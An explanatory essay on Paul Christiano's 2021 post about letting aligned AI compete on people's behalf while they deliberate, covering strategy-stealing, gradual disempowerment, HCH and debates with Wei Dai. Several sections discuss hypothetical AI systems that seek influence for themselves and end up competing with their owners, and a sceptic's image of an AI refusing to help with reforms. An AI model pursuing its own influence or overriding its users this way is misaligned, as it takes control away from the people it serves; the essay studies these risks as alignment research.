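# Paul Christiano's "Decoupling deliberation from competition" (2021)

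## The post and the problem it addresses

"Decoupling deliberation from competition" is a short essay by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want from them. The post is dated 25 May 2021 on LessWrong, a discussion site that many alignment researchers use, where it is listed as a link to Christiano's blog, *AI Alignment* (LessWrong, 2021). It also appeared on the Alignment Forum, a related site for technical work. Christiano regards alignment as one step towards a larger goal, which is for people to have the chance to work out what they value without the struggle for money and power deciding the answer.

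Christiano had recently changed jobs. After a doctorate in learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn from data, he joined the AI company OpenAI and eventually ran its language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). He left at the end of January 2021, largely because he wanted to work on conceptual and theoretical questions, as he explained that spring in *AMA*, a public question session. On 27 April he announced in *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021) that he was working full-time on the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a new non-profit for research on "intent alignment", where he was the only researcher. *Decoupling deliberation from competition* followed four weeks later and contains no new research plan for ARC.

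### Deliberation, competition and intent alignment

Christiano uses "deliberation" to mean what people do to find out what they want: thinking about it, learning about the world, talking to and learning from one another, settling disagreements, and finding better ways to do all of this. He uses "competition" to mean the struggle for money, political power, attention and military strength. His examples include making money, racing to build infrastructure, political campaigns, advertising and war.

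Competition and deliberation both change the people who engage in them. Competition pushes people and communities to become the kind that can win a fight, to delegate decisions to whichever AI is available first, and to adopt the most "memetically fit" ideologies, meaning those that spread best, whatever their merits. Deliberation pushes them to become who they want to be, to delegate to an AI only when they trust its judgment more than their own, and to adopt views they really believe.

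The difference is probably easiest to see in delegation. A minister with time to deliberate can ask whether an AI adviser has better judgment than the cabinet. If rivals already use such an adviser, the minister has to consider the disadvantages of waiting, and may well start using it without ever deciding whether its judgment is better. Christiano thinks competition will probably speed up and grow more complex over the next hundred years, especially as AI systems begin to replace humans and compete on their behalf. He fears that it will derail deliberation and take humanity somewhere it does not want to go.

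Christiano uses "intent alignment" to describe an AI system's motives, not its knowledge or skill. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he defined an AI system A as aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". If A buys apples because it believes H likes them, when H prefers oranges, A has made a mistake but is still aligned. An aligned system would also try to resolve its doubts about H's preferences in the way H wants, weighing how much the decision matters to H, how sure it is of its guess, and how annoying it would be to ask.

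The definition leaves out the problem of figuring out which thing is right. Christiano had once used "the alignment problem" more broadly, to include both clarifying human values and building AI systems that share them. He narrowed it because he thought the parts he removed were much less urgent and probably needed quite different techniques. He admitted that "what H wants" is an obscure phrase, and that making it clear enough to guide a machine remains part of the alignment problem. But the narrow definition leaves open what H ought to want, and in 2021 he turned to the conditions under which H could answer that question well.

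### Three arrangements for Alice and Bob

Christiano's argument uses two rivals, Alice and Bob, who have not yet decided what they want. They could compete now and deliberate after the competition is over, or leave the deliberation to their descendants. This is roughly the best they can do in a world without AI. It preserves time for deliberation but does little to stop many years of competition from changing them. By the time Alice deliberates, she will have spent her working life learning how to beat Bob, and the habits and allegiances this required will affect her thinking.

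Or they could pause the competition, work out what they want, and resume only when they have finished. This would keep competition from influencing the result of their deliberation, but Christiano calls it "a tall order", because a ceasefire is not enough. Suppose Alice and Bob start with economies of equal size and stop fighting for thirty years of talks, during which Alice's economy grows by two per cent a year and Bob's by five. By the end, Bob's economy is well over twice the size of hers. A real pause would therefore have to halt any economic development that could later give someone an advantage.

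Pausing would also leave some people worse off. Christiano notes that many pauses would shift the balance of power, for instance by making AI or military strength less valuable, and he foresees conflict between people who would rather pause and people who would rather decouple. He does not dismiss pausing as an ambition, but he thinks it is uncertain and distant enough that humanity probably needs a stop-gap.

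A pause in Christiano's sense is much broader than a delay in AI development. A laboratory that postpones training a model still sells its existing ones, while its competitors keep training and states keep arming. Even if every laboratory agreed to wait a year, companies would keep competing for customers and parties for votes. Such delays can give researchers time for safety work, but humanity will not finish deciding what it wants in that time.

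Christiano favours decoupling, which lets competition continue but tries to keep it from affecting deliberation. Aligned AI could make this much easier than it has been before. Alice and Bob would each delegate to AI systems that make money for them, fight their wars and keep them safe while the two of them think and talk. Once they have a clearer idea of what they want, they would tell their systems how to use the influence those systems have gathered. This plan relies on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, that aligned systems can gather about as much influence as any others. Eventually, Alice's own efforts would add so little to what her AI achieves that she could stop thinking about competition and lose almost nothing.

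Strictly, pausing is a special case of decoupling in which deliberation finishes before competition starts. Delegation lets the two happen at once by giving each to a different party. Alice never has to become a good fighter, so delegation avoids the trouble with competing first. But she has to rely heavily on her AI systems, which must be competent enough to keep her safe and to isolate her from the fallout of a contest that may include war. Even then, Christiano claims only that the outcome of her deliberation "doesn't depend much" on what is happening in the background.

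### How misaligned AI couples the two

That arrangement assumes AI systems that try to do what their users want. Suppose instead that the most effective competitors are AI systems that want influence for themselves, and Bob deploys one. Alice can refuse to do the same and fall behind, or she can deploy one too. If she does, she keeps up with Bob for a time, but her own AI ends up competing with her as well as with him. In Christiano's worst case, everyone's best strategy for competing is to build and empower systems that want to compete, and in the long run those systems compete with their owners too.

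Alice and Bob might keep deliberating through all of this and even reach a wise conclusion, but it would make no difference because they would no longer have the influence they meant to direct. Christiano describes the catastrophe more in terms of values than of death or destruction. People lose most of their control over how their society's values evolve, and society ends up pursuing whatever goals the most competent AI systems typically pursue. A few weeks earlier, he had remarked that one could view alignment failures as an example of values drifting.

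This bears on an old difficulty in discussions of alignment, which often turn to what people really want or how to handle conflicting desires. Christiano considers those questions important and hard, and he doesn't try to answer them. He argues that the answers should not depend on which values are easiest to give an AI. A civilisation that lets the most profitable AI design determine how it handles uncertainty and disagreement has gone wrong, whatever the right values turn out to be.

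The constraint is persuasive because it requires so little agreement. How easily a value can enter a machine depends on training data, algorithms and the market for AI products, and people with very different moral views can accept that none of those is a reason to hold the value. Not quite everyone will want to act on this, though. Failures of decoupling often push values in a predictable direction, as Christiano points out, and someone who wants something from Earth to spread throughout the universe, no matter what, gains from coupling. He expects any real attempt at decoupling to benefit some people at others' expense and never to be "a politically clean project".

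Intent alignment also prevents only one of the ways competition can affect deliberation. People can still manipulate one another when every AI system does exactly what its user wants, which is one reason Christiano calls alignment a step towards the goal.

### A slow community in a fast world

Christiano thought it likely that the world would see explosive economic growth and something close to technological maturity within 50 to 100 years, and potentially much sooner. Yet he also expected many of the people alive today to go on being human in a familiar and comfortable way. They would want some of what technology offers, such as an end to hunger and sickness and less reason for conflict. They would also want to live apart from what they couldn't understand, and to change perhaps faster than people have in the past but never so fast that they risk losing their footing.

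He allows that the best life may well involve incomprehensible alterations of the mind or highly optimised virtual reality, but he thinks people should hold back because "we still have a job to do", which is to reach good conclusions about the long-run future. The kind of moral change that people know and trust comes from many of them thinking and talking, gradually refining their norms, making small changes to their own nature and raising new generations. Being able to make a person much smarter is no reason to do it quickly. At each stage people would do moral philosophy, political philosophy and psychology, which might hold clues about how to take the next step wisely.

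Christiano thinks a community like this is the main thread of the human story because its conclusions determine what happens to everything else, even though it might look unimportant next to whatever the AI systems are doing. He does expect humanity to hand responsibility over to AI systems someday, but long after it first could, when those systems no longer seem crazy.

Christiano's heading for this part of the post mentions the "long reflection", an idea associated with the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. *Long reflection*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, describes it as a hypothetical period in which humanity works out how best to realise its long-term potential. *What is existential security* explains that it is the second phase of the strategy for humanity in Ord's book *The Precipice*. In the first phase, humanity reaches existential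 security, a state in which the risk of extinction, unrecoverable collapse or permanent dystopia is low and stays low. People can then "take our time to reflect upon what we truly desire", as Ord writes in a passage quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*. Humanity sets about achieving its potential only after this reflection.

Christiano also wants to keep options open and leave the judgment with people. MacAskill, in a 2018 podcast interview, likewise thought it reckless to tell clever AI systems to figure out what is right and then do it. Ord and MacAskill put the reflection after the danger has passed and before any irreversible project, so it resembles a pause, but Christiano's deliberators start while the competition is still going on.

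They also differ in length. Estimates collected on the EA Forum range from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's suggestion of perhaps a million years. In the comments under his post, Christiano said he had been imagining ten years or more, possibly up to a generation, and that even this might not be realistic. He estimated that each year of delay would lose around a billionth of the future's value, which didn't worry him. At that rate, a million years would lose about a tenth of one per cent. But he doubted whether events would leave biological humans that much time.

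Critics of the long reflection, among them Felix Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson, object to its plan of securing safety first and deliberating afterwards. Removing nearly all existential risk would almost certainly require large, irreversible decisions about space colonisation, global governance and cognitive enhancement, which are the decisions the reflection is meant to consider. Decoupling is less exposed to this objection because it doesn't require safety to be complete before deliberation begins, but it faces a version of the same problem. Christiano's tentative best guess was that some or many people would take years or decades to decide what to do with their share of resources, and that agreements "reached at high speed" would first protect them from a huge competitive disadvantage for moving slowly. Those agreements would have to settle many questions before these people had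 finished deliberating.

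## How aligned AI could compete on people's behalf

In Christiano's plan, Alice delegates to an AI, deliberates while it competes for her, and then directs the influence it has gathered. Each step depends on an assumption that he mostly leaves implicit.

An AI can compete effectively on Alice's behalf only if she owns resources it can use and it is both intent-aligned and about as capable as any AI her rivals could deploy. If aligned systems earn half as much as unaligned ones, she must again choose between falling behind Bob and empowering a system that seeks influence for itself.

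The AI has to gain "flexible influence", meaning influence that people can decide how to use later. Money is a good example. A factory that can only make paperclips is not flexible, nor is a treaty that permanently binds Alice to one view of how the galaxies should be used. Alice must also keep what the AI gains, so courts or their successors must continue to treat its earnings as her property.

While Alice deliberates, her AI must protect her without constantly consulting her. One reader of the 2021 post doubted that it could. In a strange enough situation, Alice may not know what she intends, and her AI may be unable to guess. It then has to ask her, and she has to deliberate about the competition she had handed over to it. Rivals have reason to create such situations because surprise gives them an advantage, and new technology creates more of them. The reader expected people to be overwhelmed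 fairly quickly unless something limited the competition. Christiano's best answer is probably a default he had suggested two years earlier, in which the AI gets into a good position to influence the world and asks its user later.

The last step is the most demanding for intent alignment, because Alice's AI must still do what she asks once she has decided. By then, it may have rebuilt itself several times and may control far more than she first gave it.

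### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano argued in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) that Alice may be at only a small disadvantage if she doesn't yet know what she wants and an unaligned AI already has definite goals. An AI whose goal is paperclips can start working towards them at once, but Christiano assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. If the unaligned AI runs a profitable business, for example, an aligned AI can run the same kind of business and pay the money into a different bank account.

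The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In some symmetric games, the second player cannot have a guaranteed win, because the first player could have used the same winning strategy. The first player doesn't need to copy the opponent's moves or even observe them. Christiano explained in the comments that he imagined the aligned AI finding its strategy by the same procedure the unaligned AI had used.

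Christiano thinks the long-term outcome depends on which outcomes are possible and on how much influence each set of preferences has. People can do little about which outcomes are possible, since that mostly depends on facts about distant stars, but they can change how much influence different preferences have. One of the main ways preferences gain influence is through the resources controlled by the agents who hold them. Resources are also what an aligned AI can most easily gather by the same methods as an unaligned one.

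Suppose unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99. If the humans divide into 99 groups, each as effective as the AI, there are a hundred equal competitors, so the humans should end up with 99 per cent of the influence. Christiano took this argument from the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor, who proved a version of it in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*.

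Taylor considers games in which the players divide a fixed total of 1 and the rules treat every player alike. The result may depend on a fact *x* that nobody knows. She proves that a coalition of at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number above 1, can secure an expected share of at least (*k* − 1)/*k* whatever *x* is, if it knows the other players' policies. For *k* = 100, this gives Christiano's 99 per cent.

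The proof again splits the majority into *k* − 1 groups the size of the minority. Each group picks its actions at random from the same probability distribution the minority uses. Since the rules treat everyone alike, each group has the same expected share as the minority, so the minority's expected share is at most 1/*k*. The groups don't need to coordinate with one another, so the majority needs no more coordination than the minority does.

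The theorem guarantees less when the majority doesn't divide so neatly. Suppose five people each put in a dollar and pick red or blue, and everyone who picked the more popular colour pays a dollar to be shared among the rest. Two allies agree to pick different colours. If the other three all pick blue, those three lose everything. If the three split, their best result is a combined loss of 50 cents, which leaves three fifths of the players with half of the money. A comment under Taylor's post makes the general point that a majority can lose a symmetric game.

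Taylor worried more about copying, because a good way to gain resources usually depends on one's situation. For example, a company that owns a harbour can charge ships to use it, but 99 imitators without harbours can't copy that strategy. She suggested treating an action in her model as a way of turning one's own situation into a plan for gathering resources, but she didn't find it obvious how to interpret another agent's policy that way. Christiano's idea of matching the search procedure partly addresses this, because a good planner in a different situation would find a different plan, though it doesn't settle whether that plan would be equally good.

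Another question is how humans come to hold 99 per cent of the resources. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented that if people had solved alignment, held that much and weren't fighting one another, they would probably keep it. But he mostly worried about worlds in which people fail to solve alignment and so deploy unaligned systems, which he expected to get most of the resources.

### When people want other things

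Humans spend money on things besides the distant future, such as holidays and their parents' care, while an unaligned AI might invest everything it has. Christiano shows how this could shrink humans' 99 per cent share. If humans put only a tenth of their resources into influencing the future, they contribute 9.9 units against the AI's 1. The AI's share is then 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9 per cent, which he rounds to 10.

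Christiano considers this tolerable, since the AI gains a one-time advantage that the majority might even recover, for instance by taxing savers. But the AI's final share depends heavily on the starting point. If humans and unaligned AI each begin with half of the resources, and humans again invest only a tenth of theirs, the AI ends up with about 91 per cent. The advantage also recurs if people later spend what they invested. If they spend nine tenths of it, and both sides earn the same returns, the AI that began with 1 per cent ends up with about half.

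Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often criticizes Christiano's proposals, called this treatment "too glib". He argued that people might conclude on reflection that they should have cared far more about the long term, and by then even a one-time loss could have deprived them of much of the universe's potential value. Christiano agreed that he was worried about people who don't understand or care about the long-term future, especially those who hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

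### Where the symmetry breaks

Christiano lists eleven ways strategy-stealing could fail, starting with AI alignment, which he thinks is the most important, and ending with unequal saving. If smart AI systems inevitably pursue paperclips, "build a really smart AI" is an excellent plan for someone who wants a universe full of paperclips, but nobody who wants anything else can copy it. Strategy-stealing therefore depends first on alignment, and Christiano can set alignment researchers the fairly modest target of making AI compatible with strategy-stealing, leaving the question of what the future should contain to later deliberation.

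Human bodies are another weakness. An AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems people live on. Machines are vulnerable too, because they need complicated infrastructure, but an aligned AI has to protect both its infrastructure and Alice. It can't easily do without her, because "do what Alice wants" is a simple instruction only while it can ask her. Christiano thinks people could, in the extreme, go into cold storage until it was safe to revive them, though most would hate the idea and he thinks it almost certainly won't come to that. Alice couldn't deliberate during the competition if she were frozen, although she would wake up unchanged by it.

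Some agents may not mind risking the destruction of the world, which would let them use productive but dangerous technologies that a cautious AI must avoid. Christiano doesn't consider this a big problem, because people who want to kill everyone seem much more likely to cause extinction than people who are merely careless. He admits that this is true of present technology and could change. When Dai pointed out that some people do want everyone dead, for instance to end suffering, Christiano agreed that they also have an advantage, and that it might deserve its own entry on the list.

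Coordination may be harder to dismiss. AI systems with simple, explicit goals could write down a compromise and act as one large, efficient coalition. People who don't yet know what they want can't do this as easily, and might never form 99 coalitions that work as well. Christiano, who credits Dai with emphasising this problem, suggests that they hold lotteries. A hundred groups could pool their resources and draw lots for control of the pool. Each group would keep the same expected influence, and the winner would get the benefits of scale. The groups could also delay the draw until they were wiser, and bargain over how to use the resources before anyone knew who would win. As Christiano says, this seems workable among people who trust each other to behave decently if they win. It is much less attractive to anyone who expects the winner to do something terrible.

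Christiano thinks strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but is close enough to the truth that people can basically act as if it were. He adds that a large human majority can also simply stop a minority from doing something bad. In a poll attached to the essay, 23 readers estimated the probability that the approximation is good enough to act on. The median was 28 per cent, and only four readers went above 50.

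The readers may be too harsh if the alternative is to have no default at all. Most of the failures Christiano describes change how much influence people keep, and a plan that preserves 90 per cent of it is still good. But several of the failures get worse as the human majority shrinks, and a starting majority of 99 to 1 is a generous assumption.

### Can an obedient AI plan far enough ahead?

Christiano wants AI systems like Alice's to be "corrigible", which roughly means that they keep their users informed, in control and able to correct them. He had described such systems as serving their users' short-term preferences. Dai's main objection is that this is in fundamental tension with long-run success. People make mistakes and overlook opportunities, so an AI that defers to them will do worse than one that plans directly for a distant goal, especially when unaligned systems can exploit the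 mistakes. An AI that acts only on what its user understands also has to pass up strategies that are too subtle for the user.

Christiano replied that he meant something more like telling the AI to make money and ensure that its user stays in control of the resulting company and its profits, or, better still, to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". He did not mean orders such as starting a car company because car companies are profitable. Such instructions to gain influence count as short-term because Alice wants the influence and the control now, whatever she later does with them.

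Dai thought this reply used "short-term preferences" far more broadly than Christiano's earlier examples, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday or fixing a bug without causing new ones. Dai suspected that the term had a narrow meaning when Christiano argued that his AI would be safe and a much broader one when he argued that it could compete. Christiano answered that the narrow examples described components used in training, and that the AI people deployed would know everything unaligned systems knew about which resources were useful. He also meant the preferences a user would have on reflection, so the AI could pursue a resource whose value Alice had never noticed.

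Elsewhere in the comments, Dai compared Alice's position to playing chess against a superhuman AI. She can see that her opponent is getting into better positions, but seeing this doesn't help her. She can only hand every move to her own AI that plays directly to win. Christiano did not answer the comparison, having already said that he probably wouldn't have time to continue the discussion.

Alice could let an AI choose every chess move and still keep the prize, so the chess example doesn't refute the mechanism. But she would have little control along the way. She couldn't check whether a particular move served her, or even whether she was still in control in the sense she cares about, and would have to rely on the AI's judgment of both. In Christiano's reply, delegation becomes competitive because people trust the AI with more, so any flaw in its alignment would also do more harm.

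### Do slow people have time?

Even a perfect delegate must eventually wait for Alice if she is to make the most important decisions herself. A commenter on the 2021 post asked about space colonisation. Competitors would want to launch as soon as possible to reach the stars first, and some ships would travel so far that the people on them could never talk to those on Earth again. People would have to finish deliberating before launch, pause the race, or find some way to send their deliberation along.

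Christiano was optimistic about all of these. Alice could buy a share in every ship and put a trusted delegate on board, perhaps a software emulation of a human mind. Or she could stay at home, finish thinking, and send instructions to ships that had left years before. The commenter suggested cryptographic signatures so that the ships would obey only genuine instructions. Christiano thought this arrangement was unlikely to be needed. He thought its main weakness was that anyone who compromised the people at home could also command the ships.

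Christiano's optimism depended mostly on speed. He guessed that minds running on mature technology might think about a million times faster than biological humans. They could do a million years' worth of thinking in one calendar year, while colonisation would take decades or millennia. The commenter pointed out that this doesn't help biological humans, and Christiano agreed. During this exchange, he came to doubt whether biological humans would get even ten years.

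Christiano thinks humanity as a whole would lose little from each year of delay, so it could easily wait. An individual competitor might lose far more, particularly if nearby stars belong to whoever reaches them first. The commenter inferred that Christiano expects a successful worldwide pause before mature colonisation. Christiano expected strong global coordination by then and thought people would probably abandon the first-come rule, but he didn't know whether any pause would last long enough for biological humans to matter. So decoupling may require some of the pausing it was meant to replace, at least in space.

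Dai has since moved further towards supporting a pause in AI development. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he writes that without a long pause, perhaps of several decades, at least one serious risk other than AI takeover will probably remain unacceptably high. One of his examples is the welfare of AI systems, and protecting it may require understanding consciousness. A delegate can earn Alice a lot of money while she thinks about consciousness, but competition may force decisions about how to treat AI systems long before she has an answer.

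### Losing power without a takeover

The argument so far has mostly been about competition between people and unaligned AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humanity could lose its influence without any AI system trying to seize it. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today largely because they cannot function without people. About 60 per cent of US output goes to workers, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and the soldiers might refuse an order. Even a harmful ideology needs enough living believers to spread it.

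AI could remove each of these dependencies. Companies that keep humans closely involved would lose to those that don't, and governments would face similar pressure from their rivals. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already the case in some states funded by oil revenue. Changes in one area would speed up changes in the others, because companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient".

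This is most damaging to the first step of Christiano's mechanism. Alice and Bob start with their own economies, but most real people's main economic asset is their labour, which AI would make less valuable, so they may have little to hand to a delegate. Taylor's theorem would still hold if humans collectively owned 99 per cent of everything but a few thousand of them owned nearly all of it. Governments could tax AI profits and give everybody a share, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

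People who do own capital have a better case. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that owning capital doesn't protect people when technology changes quickly. Millidge's example is the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. But an aligned AI would presumably have advised the aristocrats to sell some land and invest in cotton mills. In *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (2025), Raymond Douglas, one of Kulveit's coauthors, lists this kind of reply among the most prominent objections to their paper, and compares strategy-stealing to investing in index funds. Someone who owns a little of every company doesn't need to know which will win. Douglas doubts that the property rights behind such a portfolio will hold by default, and complains that many attempts to model the future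 take them for granted.

The two sides agree more on remedies than this suggests. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing "AI delegates" that represent people's interests faithfully and are better able to keep up with the competition. Douglas thinks that aligned delegates that can bargain efficiently with one another would greatly reduce many of the dangers, though some would remain. Some technologies, such as certain drugs, can make people self-destructive without giving anyone a competitive advantage. Alice would be no safer from this if she had more money.

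Others dispute that handing decisions to AI is a loss. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the paper, describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and suggests that aligned AI could increase their effective control over events. Christiano would accept much of this for decisions about running companies or winning wars, but he wants people to keep deciding what the resulting influence is used for, at least until they have good reason to trust an AI to decide.

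Some defenders of alignment also expect people to ask their AI systems for advice and correct course in time. One sceptic answered that a wise and well-behaved AI might politely tell people they need to massively reform their government, then refuse to help with anything that could destabilise it. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the paper in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* but knew of no good solution.

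Critics in 2026 have questioned the paper's assumptions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress while people gradually lose power. A similar objection applies to Christiano, who expects competition to accelerate, but an interruption would mostly help him by giving slow people more time. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the EA Forum, questions whether today's institutions serve people well enough for the paper's account of their decline to work. If they don't, delegates would be competing from the start under rules that favour somebody else.

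The same essay describes a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo that is directly relevant to Christiano's last step. Sahoo argues that because humans are inefficient, they will delegate more and more to AI and lose their own abilities until they can no longer resist. After thirty years of leaving business and war to her AI, Alice needs to understand the world well enough to give it sensible instructions and notice if it doesn't follow them, but she doesn't need to be able to run a company or fight a war herself.

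## From considered judgment to real human deliberation

Alice might not need to think for thirty years if an AI could work out what she would eventually decide. Long before 2021, Christiano had tried to define what a person would conclude after enough thought. *Decoupling deliberation from competition* doesn't mention that earlier work, so the connection is an inference. Both address the problem that people want AI to act on the views they would hold after careful thought, but haven't done that thinking yet.

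### Answers that survive reflection

Christiano's definition starts with a function J, which immediately returns an answer to any question. Alice receives a question and has a few days to answer it. She can write programs, run experiments, talk to friends and ask J as many questions as she likes. R[J] is the function that maps each question to the answer Alice writes down at the end. It should be at least as good as J, since she can copy J's answer whenever she has nothing better.

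J is Alice's considered judgment when J = R[J]. She can then consult J on every related question, spend days looking for a reason to disagree, and still reach the answer J would have given her at the start. Christiano calls this a reflective equilibrium, because further reflection leaves her views unchanged.

Christiano illustrates the definition with chess. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win from a position where White has three legal moves. Alice asks J about the position after each move. If J returns "no" for the first two and "yes" for the third, she answers yes, because White can choose the third. If it were Black's turn, she would answer yes only if White could still force a win after every possible reply. If the position is already checkmate, she can answer without J.

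Now suppose J = R[J]. J must be right about finished games, because Alice is. It must also be right about positions one move from the end. If it weren't, Alice would correct it using the right answers about finished games, and R[J] would differ from J. The same reasoning works two moves from the end, then three, and so on back to the opening. So Alice's considered judgment about chess is perfect, even if she is a weak player.

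This argument works only if the game is guaranteed to end. If the answers for two positions depend on each other, J can return "White wins" for both or "White doesn't win" for both, and Alice will agree either way. She can avoid this circularity by asking whether White can win within a given number of moves, because that number falls with each further question.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one J satisfies J = R[J], as long as J can answer at random. Christiano limits questions and answers to one-gigabyte files, so there are finitely many of each, and a random J can be described by a finite list of probabilities. The possible lists form a closed, bounded set that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The theorem is that any continuous map from such a set to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. R is such a map because a small change in J's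 probabilities makes only a small change in the probabilities of Alice's answers.

Without randomness, a fixed point might not exist. Suppose a question instructs Alice to give the opposite of J's answer to that very question. If J always returns the same answer, Alice gives the other one, so no definite answer works. But if J returns "yes" with probability *p*, Alice answers yes with probability 1 − *p*, and the two agree when *p* is one half. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a fixed point is unique or any good.

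In a worse example, Christiano imagines that J answers every question with a text V, which persuades anyone who reads it to answer V as well. Then J = R[J], and Alice's "considered judgment" is a virus. He thinks this extreme case is unlikely, because Alice can answer some questions without consulting J. He worries more about a milder version, in which Alice searches through every possible argument for the best one. She may find one that is very persuasive but wrong, and the error can spread to other questions. He hopes she could use J to check her reasoning in enormous detail and remove errors faster than they appear. If she can't, he would restrict her to questions whose answers don't depend on themselves.

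The definition also depends on who Alice is. A four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would be no better than the child's first reaction, because the child wouldn't think to ask J how to approach the question. An adult with only a few seconds would do badly too. Christiano thinks there may be a threshold above which people know enough to ask for better methods and have the time to use them, and that an adult with a few days is probably above it. But his clearest evidence comes from subjects like chess, where checkmate provides a clear test. Moral questions have no comparable test, so Alice could share a mistake with J at every step without finding out.

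### From HCH to a training method

Christiano proposed building J from a very powerful algorithm that predicts the next entry in a log of past questions and answers. In 99 cases out of 100, J would return the algorithm's prediction. In the remaining case, Alice would work out the answer with J's help and add it to the log. If the predictions were perfect, J would equal R[J].

Choosing the practice questions is difficult because nearly all random files are gibberish. An algorithm could predict 99.999 per cent of Alice's answers to random questions and still be wrong about every question that makes sense. Christiano's remedy was to have the algorithm also predict which questions Alice would ask J, and practise on those.

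In January 2016 Christiano restated the definition as HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In this version, Alice has a machine that answers each question exactly as she would if she had the machine. In effect she consults a copy of herself, who consults another copy, and so on without end. The machine corresponds to J and again satisfies J = R[J]. He considered HCH the best precise account he had of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he thought it had plenty of problems.

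Iterated amplification uses training to approximate an endless series of Alices, which nobody could employ in practice. It begins with an AI system, X, that answers at random. Alice takes a question, breaks it into smaller ones, passes those to copies of X, and combines their answers into her own. At first the copies are useless and she can answer only easy questions. X then learns to imitate her answers, which makes its copies slightly more useful, so she can answer slightly harder questions. X learns to imitate those answers too, and so on. Alice with her copies of X corresponds to R[X], on a smaller scale. If the process ever reached a point where X answered just as Alice would with its help, X would satisfy Christiano's old equation.

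Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tried this in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* on five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. They used a hard-coded program in place of the human. The system learned the tasks from tens of thousands of examples of how to break questions down, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers.

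The program already had a correct way to split up every question. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether people can do the same for interesting real-world problems. Christiano also didn't know whether systems trained towards HCH could match the full abilities of the algorithms behind them, and he saw a conflict between ability and faithfulness. If Alice is very cautious about which suggestions she accepts, the system is more likely to reflect her views but will probably be less capable.

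In the 2021 AMA, a reader asked whether a person inside such a scheme, given vast resources, might care about something more than the assigned question and answer in whatever way did the most good. Christiano mostly didn't think this was a major issue. He pictured a process with contractors, supervisors and discussion of difficult cases, in which the human "is just not making that many value calls". By then, at least, he didn't expect amplification to depend on one person's deep moral judgment at every step.

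### Computing a judgment or protecting people

If J could be trusted, Alice would have little reason to deliberate. A machine could use J to work out what to do and then do it. It would have the answer before Bob gained any advantage, and advertisers couldn't influence the imaginary Alice who produced it. The real Alice wouldn't need courts to protect her property during decades of reflection.

In the 2021 post, Christiano wants AI to keep real people safe while they think, which requires the AI to understand much less about them. The AI has to know what it means for Alice to be fed, healthy and free from threats, but it doesn't have to know what she will conclude about population ethics. Alice also has more than a few days to reach her conclusions, and she can change her mind after raising a child or because Bob asks a question she would never have thought of. However, she is slow, and Bob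 can also lie to her.

Christiano returns to computed judgment in what he considers one of the "weirdest cases" of decoupling, in which people might build an AI that only has to think about what humans would want, and stop deferring to any actual humans. He regards even this as a change in the human story, not its end, as if people had packed up and moved into a simulation that felt like home. As with any handover to AI, he expects a long delay, in this case until everyone is ready.

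The delay makes sense given the weaknesses of J = R[J]. The equation tests only whether Alice agrees with herself, so an error in a computed judgment could be invisible to everyone. Living people may notice that a society built on their conclusions is going badly, although a community can also agree on a mistake for centuries. Waiting still lets them compute the answer later, with better philosophy and more experience of AI, whereas people who have handed over the decision may be unable to take it back.

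Even in the meantime, Alice's AI has to predict some of her judgments, since it is supposed to serve the preferences she would have on reflection. As her delegate, it mostly has to predict her answers to near-term questions, such as whether she would approve of buying a particular company. It can do this without settling what she would want for the galaxy.

### Did Christiano change his aims?

Christiano's 2016 exchange with Wei Dai is strong evidence that he had not given up on computing people's values and settled for protecting them when he moved from HCH to the slow human community of 2021. Dai doubted that Christiano's approach could cope with philosophy. Christiano replied that AI had to meet only a "lower bar". It should want to defer to human views about philosophy, and it should understand roughly how people want to reflect and how they want to handle their uncertainty in the meantime.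 So he was already telling Dai in the year he published his account of HCH that AI could be safe without having the answers HCH was meant to define.

Dai didn't think the bar was low. Christiano had compared the AI to an employee who is bad at philosophy but thinks a hundred times faster than the employer, and said that such an employee could surely still defer. Dai asked how the employee would recognise a philosophical problem, since most people don't realise that they should feel uncertain about ethics or decision theory.

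He then described a case in which deferring would help little. A trading partner proposes to merge its AI with Alice's under a new design that is supposed to be safer and to divide control fairly. Her AI can't find a flaw, but it isn't sure the design would preserve her values in the long run, so it asks her. Every second she spends thinking weakens her bargaining position. Her AI also advises her not to read the other side's arguments, because a superintelligent AI wrote them and they might take over her mind.

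Christiano liked the example and admitted that he hadn't thought of bargaining as a competitive advantage before. He argued that if AI could learn to answer such questions well enough, people could give their philosophical guidance during training, when nobody was rushing them. Otherwise, he thought, any other approach would probably face the same time pressure. This fairly defends his approach against its rivals, but leaves open what Alice should do about the merger.

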